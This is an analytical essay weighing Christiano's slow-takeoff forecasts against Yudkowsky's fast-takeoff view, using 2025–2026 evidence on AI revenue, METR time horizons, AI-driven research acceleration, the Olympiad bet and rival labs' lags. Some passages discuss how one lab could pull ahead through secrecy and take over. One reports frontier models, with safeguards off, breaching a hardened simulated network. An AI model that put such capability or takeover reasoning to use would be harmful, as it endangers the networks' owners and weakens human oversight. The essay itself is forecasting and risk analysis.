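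Until a fast takeoff begins, the test can only count against one. Christiano accepted this and didn't see it as unfair. If Alice expects the world to end on a fixed date and Bob expects it to end at some random moment before then, every day that passes quietly makes Bob's view less likely, and only the world ending could make it more likely.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to overtake language models, objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for him. He doesn't regard language models as early versions of AGI, so he can't predict their revenue from his belief in a fast takeoff, just as a physicist can't derive the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy. The law doesn't imply an even spread of half-lives from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, either. A physicist would work out the half-life from other knowledge, and Byrnes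 would forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large their markets are.

Christiano answered that this works for claims about AGI but not for claims about takeoff. He argued that if language models transform the world before AGI arrives, takeoff has been slow, whatever AGI later does. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also predicting that systems short of AGI won't transform the world. Byrnes accepted this point. He expected AI to have less impact than the agricultural or industrial revolution until it was importantly different from language models. Before then, he thought, language models might become as important as the internet, which he valued at more than $10 trillion. Christiano thought that figure too high. He also asked what principle would allow $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion, if Byrnes put all his probability between the two.

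Byrnes also thought the first $1 billion was no evidence, because everyone should have seen it coming. He said the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s. Christiano disagreed that it was obvious, because few people could have been sure beforehand that training a network to imitate human text would produce customer support, marketing copy and useful computer code. His own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%.

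The result depends heavily on where the range starts. If it runs from $100 billion to $10 trillion, because lower revenues were never plausible, then revenue of $130 billion favours slow takeoff by a factor of only 1.06. Yudkowsky's remark in 2021 about a hundred-billion-dollar industry gives this higher starting point some support, since he made it before AI earned that much. But he only described such an industry as possible, and he said in the same conversation that he expected regulation to keep most useful AI from earning much. A fair estimate of the factor is probably between 1.06 and 3.2, and only revenue in the trillions would be strong evidence against Byrnes's range.

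Revenue may not be the best test of Byrnes's view. He expected language models to level off at a point where they mainly assist skilled people instead of replacing them. High revenue would be consistent with this, since companies could pay a lot for assistance. Evidence that companies were replacing skilled people with language models would count against his view, even if revenue were small.

### The 2022 prediction

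In his 2022 reply to Soares, Christiano expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year or more to other fields, with a median guess of about $1 trillion. This is a better test than a simple revenue forecast because it ties AI's economic value to its effect on research. If AI doubled the pace of AI research while hardly anybody else had a use for it, the world would look much more like Yudkowsky's picture of a powerful prototype in a laboratory.

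No published measurement shows that AI has yet doubled the overall pace of research, so the prediction is still open. AI's value for uses other than improving AI is already close to Christiano's minimum. AI revenue of $130 billion to $150 billion includes some sales to people who are improving AI, but customers normally pay less than a product is worth to them. If they gained $2 of value for every $1 they paid, the total value would be $260 billion to $300 billion. Reaching $1 trillion would take about two more doublings.

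Christiano also expected the systems that speed up research to be technically similar to the ones that earn money elsewhere. So far they are, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they use in their own research, or closely related ones. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept this too and say that the system that matters hasn't been built. Christiano suspected that the two sides might agree about the next five years. If they did, he wrote, Soares and Yudkowsky shouldn't cite anything from those years as evidence for their view over his. Presumably he shouldn't cite anything from those years as evidence for his view either.

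### Spending, revenue and growth

Almost all the predictions that have come true concern money going into AI. Christiano predicted that investors would spend largely in the hope of future profit, and they have. ABC News reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, although the company told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Much of the loss came from accounting charges rather than ordinary business. Of a $104 billion loss over nine months, $94 billion was an adjustment related to financing agreements. OpenAI's losses are more straightforward. Landymore puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, and Forlini says the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year.

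Anthropic has also promised to pay $900.9 billion for computing power and related purchases, with about half due by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. The total is about 11 years of revenue at October's run rate. The contracts make sense only if sales keep growing fast, and the company warns in its filing that growth may slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Yudkowsky had expected investment to take off mainly if AI became hugely profitable, but investors moved earlier than that. Christiano understood them better, which matters because his wider argument requires people to fund an AI before it has proved itself. But a boom based on expected profits would look the same if investors were wrong. The amount invested shows that many rich groups want the same thing, but not that AI has changed what the rest of the economy can produce.

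Sales to customers are better evidence of an economic effect, though they can understate or overstate it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that when several companies compete, their earnings may be much smaller than the value they create, and may not rise much as the technology improves. But some customers are start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money. Adding together Nvidia's sales, the capital budgets and the laboratories' revenue would also count much of the money more than once, because it passes from one company to the next.

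World output, about $120 trillion a year, is the measure least affected by these problems, and AI accounts for very little of it. Ordinary growth of 3% adds about $3.6 trillion a year, and the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic equals about two weeks of that growth. Doubling output in four years would require growth of 19% a year, which means adding about $19 trillion more than ordinary growth does in the first year.

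Building data centres counts as output even if nobody uses them. The four big companies' capital spending rose by about $330 billion in 2026, nearly 0.3% of world output. The boom may have added a bit less than that to growth, because some of the money would have gone into other investment and some of the rise reflects higher prices. In 2021 Yudkowsky allowed that such spending might add hundreds of billions to GDP. The effect can look much larger in one country. The newsletter *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework*, written when GPT-5 was new, remarks that "essentially all net economic growth is now AI", in a passage that goes on to discuss the cost of building data centres. That is a commentator's remark, not an official estimate. Even if it were right for the United States, growth from construction would fade when construction stopped rising, unless the finished data centres made other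 work more productive.

A separate difficulty for gradualists is that AI revenue may be growing too fast. Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in ten months. If the whole industry grew at that pace, its revenue would go from $130 billion to $19 trillion in about two years. If AI output grew tenfold a year until it exceeded human output, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own output test. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, which suggests that the industry as a whole is growing more slowly. For takeoff to be gradual by that test, revenue has to keep growing for years, but at a rate of roughly threefold a year or less.

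## Has recent progress been smooth, and have rivals stayed close?

Revenue measures what AI can do only indirectly, so tests of ability are more relevant to the disagreement. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually, and Yudkowsky thought they might improve suddenly, but they never made a bet on it. They agreed on terms for only one forecast, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

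### The Olympiad bet

After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his and Yudkowsky's forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest of six hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the year's hardest problem. Silver and bronze didn't count because he thought them much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

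On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's account that the system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The system was a language model that didn't rely on methods specific to contest mathematics. Google also reached gold at the same Olympiad. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of 2025. The market resolved to yes, which he confirmed.

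Yudkowsky won, though not by much. He had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have moved only about 10% towards Christiano. Christiano thought a smaller update would be reasonable, as neither had studied the question for long. One commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, in which case Yudkowsky's view was fairly ordinary.

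Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that abilities arrive when somebody makes the engineering effort, rather than on a schedule set by the steady growth of models. That change would multiply the odds of a hard takeoff by 2.3, cancelling most of the support for slow takeoff from his revenue test, which favours it by a factor of at most 3.2. But he didn't think the bet was much evidence about crowded fields, because people had invested little in automated theorem proving.

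Progress toward gold was fairly gradual, since a Google DeepMind system reached silver level in July 2024, one point short of gold. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem seems to have held up, partly on a technicality. The 2024 system solved problem 6, normally the hardest, but his rules used problem 3 instead if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024, and the system failed on problem 3. In 2025, neither company's system solved problem 6.

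Yudkowsky pointed out that he and Christiano had arrived at this bet only after he had named several things that seemed likelier in Christiano's world than in his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano said the programmer salaries were not his prediction. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but he couldn't find terms that would pay Yudkowsky much before the end of the world.

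### How long a task can AI finish?

The longest record of coding ability comes from METR, which measures what it calls time horizons, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

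The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long a person would take, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do half of everything a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times come to them without background knowledge, like a new hire. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

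| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks because METR's old ones had become unreliable above 16 hours. The figure for Opus 4.6 is especially uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the sizes of the steps on either side of it are also very uncertain.

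From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from one hour to 27 hours would have taken 33 months, but it took about 20. That put AI 13 months ahead of the trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires to count a jump. Ten years is a high threshold in a field that moves this fast, but the table doesn't show a jump by a lower one either. From 2025 on, each model's horizon was at most two to three times that of the model above it, and OpenAI and Anthropic took turns in the lead. Christiano expected this pattern in coding assistants, although they improved faster than his revenue forecast implied.

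Estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons are shorter when they start from a later date. METR's January 2026 estimates were 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in November. Progress seems to have sped up around 2023 or 2024 and then stayed near the new rate. The choice of tasks affects the estimates considerably. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with hardly any change in the models. Other choices matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way.

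AI ability could be accelerating even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI made the easier gain in 2023 and 2024. If the horizon has kept doubling at the same rate since then, AI ability has probably been rising faster.

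Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, given how much companies were spending on new kinds of training. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, close to the January guess, though it had changed its tasks by then.

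AI looks much less impressive on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's internal figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. METR warns that AI does worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The internal figures are more relevant to takeoff through AI-run research, and so far they suggest people will have more time to react than METR's chart does.

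### Has the pace doubled at Anthropic?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, which is faster than the trend but hardly a break with earlier progress. Chan and colleagues describe the last few years' progress as "rapid but largely steady".

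Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models on them by trial and error. Epoch found no speed-up on another test, in which models had no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results to compare. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests.

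Stronger evidence of a change comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that share applies to the whole increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

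Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called this the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes backwards from the overall pace to the researchers:

1. Ability depends on computing power as well as software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
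2. Finding software improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace for months takes more still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The second step, though, depends on the assumption that researchers' work counts for half of the result. If it counted for two-thirds, improving software 2.5 times as fast would require about four times the work instead of six.

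If Cotra is even roughly right, AI has already more than doubled the pace of software research at one company, and the milestone in Christiano's 2022 prediction is very near or just past. AI's value to other fields is already close to the minimum he predicted for that point, which fits his view much better than Yudkowsky's. But Cotra also notes that naively extrapolating the speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. Christiano's own schedule is nearly as fast, with the pace doubling again after six months and then after three.

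METR's results allow a less dramatic interpretation. Its estimate fell as low as 1.1 in some analyses, and to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and suspected a substantial one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well. A one-off gain from a larger model would result from spending, as Christiano's theory suggests, and wouldn't compound in the way Cotra fears.

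### How steady gains produce abrupt results

Some other results from 2026 look far from steady. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

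A score like this can jump even when the underlying ability rises steadily, because each project needs a certain level of skill, and an agent just below that level fails as completely as one far below it. A common way to model this, which METR also uses for its curves, is to assume that the *odds* of success (successes divided by failures) grow by a constant factor over equal periods. Between the two dates, the odds rose from 1:39 to about 1:1.4, a 27-fold increase in 13 months. The top and bottom rows of this table apply the same factor to the 13 months before and after.

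| Date | Odds of success | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (calculated) | 1 to 1,070 | 0.1% |
| October 2025 (measured) | 1 to 39 | 2.5% |
| November 2026 (measured) | 1 to 1.4 | 41.3% |
| December 2027 (calculated) | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The pace is the same in every row, but the last column shows almost no change for about a year and then the automation of nearly all of this work over the next two years or so. The last step, from 21% to 41.3%, nearly doubled the percentage, but in terms of odds it amounts to about four months of progress at the average rate, the same as Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index. We can't tell from two points whether the odds grew at a constant rate between them, and agents may well get stuck on projects that need something they lack. Still, the agreement between the two measures suggests that Fable was an ordinary step forward that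 happened to come where the curve is steep.

Hacking shows the effect more starkly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The newer Astra model's median cost was $168. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got some extra access through a mistake in the setup, but the network was hardened and had no deliberate weaknesses. Such an attack has many stages that must all succeed, so small gains in reliability multiply. There was an intermediate step in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, poorly defended network, but eight months gives defenders of real networks little time to prepare.

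The number of solved problems in mathematics has jumped. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The previous record was four in a year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the Olympiad gold medals.

Open problems are the ones people haven't solved, so many of them lie a little beyond what the best mathematicians can do. An AI whose ability rises steadily will solve almost none until it reaches that level, and then a great many. The number of results also depends on how many problems the AI tries. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. A model that succeeded on only 1% would still have produced 40 results if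 anyone had run it on the same list. These old problems are a kind of overhang, since AI could use up decades of accumulated questions within months.

Yudkowsky had described this pattern in 2021, in his response to Christiano's essay (transcribed by Yudkowsky and Christiano). He granted that some part of any process will always look continuous, but added that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". He pointed out that AlphaFold foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He also argued that the September 11 attacks, which killed 3,000 people, did not have to be preceded by an attack with a small plane that killed 100. Even if they had been, he said, the world's response would still have jumped after the larger attack.

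Christiano can accept nearly all of this. Soon after the 2021 dialogues, he told a critic that he was predicting relatively continuous growth in AI performance, and that this didn't imply that AI was safe or even that the danger would emerge gradually. Both sides therefore expected abrupt results on some tests, so such results do little to decide between them. They do weaken one reassurance people take from gradualism, that there will be time to react to a dangerous ability after it first appears in a weak form. People had about a year to react with the Remote Labor Index, but on the institute's hardest network AI went from never succeeding to always succeeding, with no weak version in between.

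### How far behind are the rivals?

Fable 5.2 led Epoch's index only briefly. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch was reporting a rough tie with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI can't have built a model in eight days, so it must already have been close behind when Fable 5.2 was released.

Models that tie on an index can still differ in usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, which matters if they are to do AI research without people. The order was different in hacking, where Anthropic's model was the first to beat the British institute's small network and OpenAI's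 models later beat the hardest one.

These differences are a few months at most. Four months is near the bottom of the range of leads that Kokotajlo once thought might be enough for one project to take over, and he was describing a soft takeoff, with progress already much faster than it is today. For a lead this short to be decisive now, AI-run research would have to speed up sharply before the follower caught up.

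METR's assessment offers slight evidence that Anthropic might be pulling ahead of its rivals. If the company really is advancing at 1.9 times the old pace while the field advances at 1.4 times, it gains half a year of progress, measured at the old pace, on the field every year. METR gives two other possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or it tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. The tie in November is also evidence against a widening lead, at least among released models.

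Newcomers have caught up before. In the discussion where Christiano answered his critic, another commenter argued that start-ups don't make the world economy jump, because none had reached a value of $1 trillion in less than a decade. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, went public at $1.5 trillion in November 2026. Its rise is evidence against the views that the first company ahead stays ahead and that single companies can't grow abruptly.

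The best models with downloadable weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run a model) come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American ones. A six-month lag would equal about seven points on Epoch's index at the rate of progress since September 2024, which seems small. But if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag means the leader can handle tasks about three times as long. American companies still use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies that do.

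Distillation is part of the reason the gap stays small. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using it to copy American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

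How rivals catch up matters for takeoff. A company that catches up through its own research can also overtake the leader, and it keeps advancing if the leader stops publishing or selling. A company that mainly copies can't begin until it has access to the leader's model. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model privately for three months before releasing it, and a rival then needs five months to match it. The rival appears to be five months behind but is really eight months behind. If the laboratory never released the model, the rival would have only the previous one to copy. So the more that rivals in late 2026 rely on copying to stay close, the less they can prevent one project from pulling away once secrecy becomes worth more than sales.

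### What the companies haven't released

The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they were open about this in late 2026. On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions in computer science, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The next day, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its unreleased models. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes that spaces can take.

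Christiano didn't expect this. He told the same critic that AI usually seems to burst onto the scene because a large private project has kept quiet while gathering its own data, and that even this seemed "to be drying up fairly quickly". Five years later, the public learned what AI could do in mathematics from a batch of several hundred papers. Yudkowsky, who expected owners to conceal startling abilities, was not much more accurate, since OpenAI and Anthropic publicised theirs. Christiano was more accurate when he said in the same discussion that AI was fairly unlikely to look very different within five years. The leading systems are still large neural networks that begin by learning from text.

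Those two days in October matter to the question of a lone winner because both companies had such a model. If either company held a private lead in mathematics, it was probably short. This is weaker evidence about other abilities, because mathematics is unusually easy to check and both companies had strong reasons to announce what they found. A company whose private model was far better at AI research would have less reason to announce it.

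Some of METR's data suggest that the hidden gap between internal and public models was small as well. METR's chart shows two unnamed internal models with the same dates as public ones, and dprkay calculated that their scores differ from the public models' scores by less than two points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. But the internal models may just be different versions of the public ones, in which case we can learn little from them about a newer model still in training.

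According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, Anthropic knows things about improving AI that its rivals don't, and it thinks those rivals could use that knowledge. There is no public estimate of how many months the knowledge is worth, and a company's score on a public index doesn't reveal it. Even METR's staff, who saw the evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
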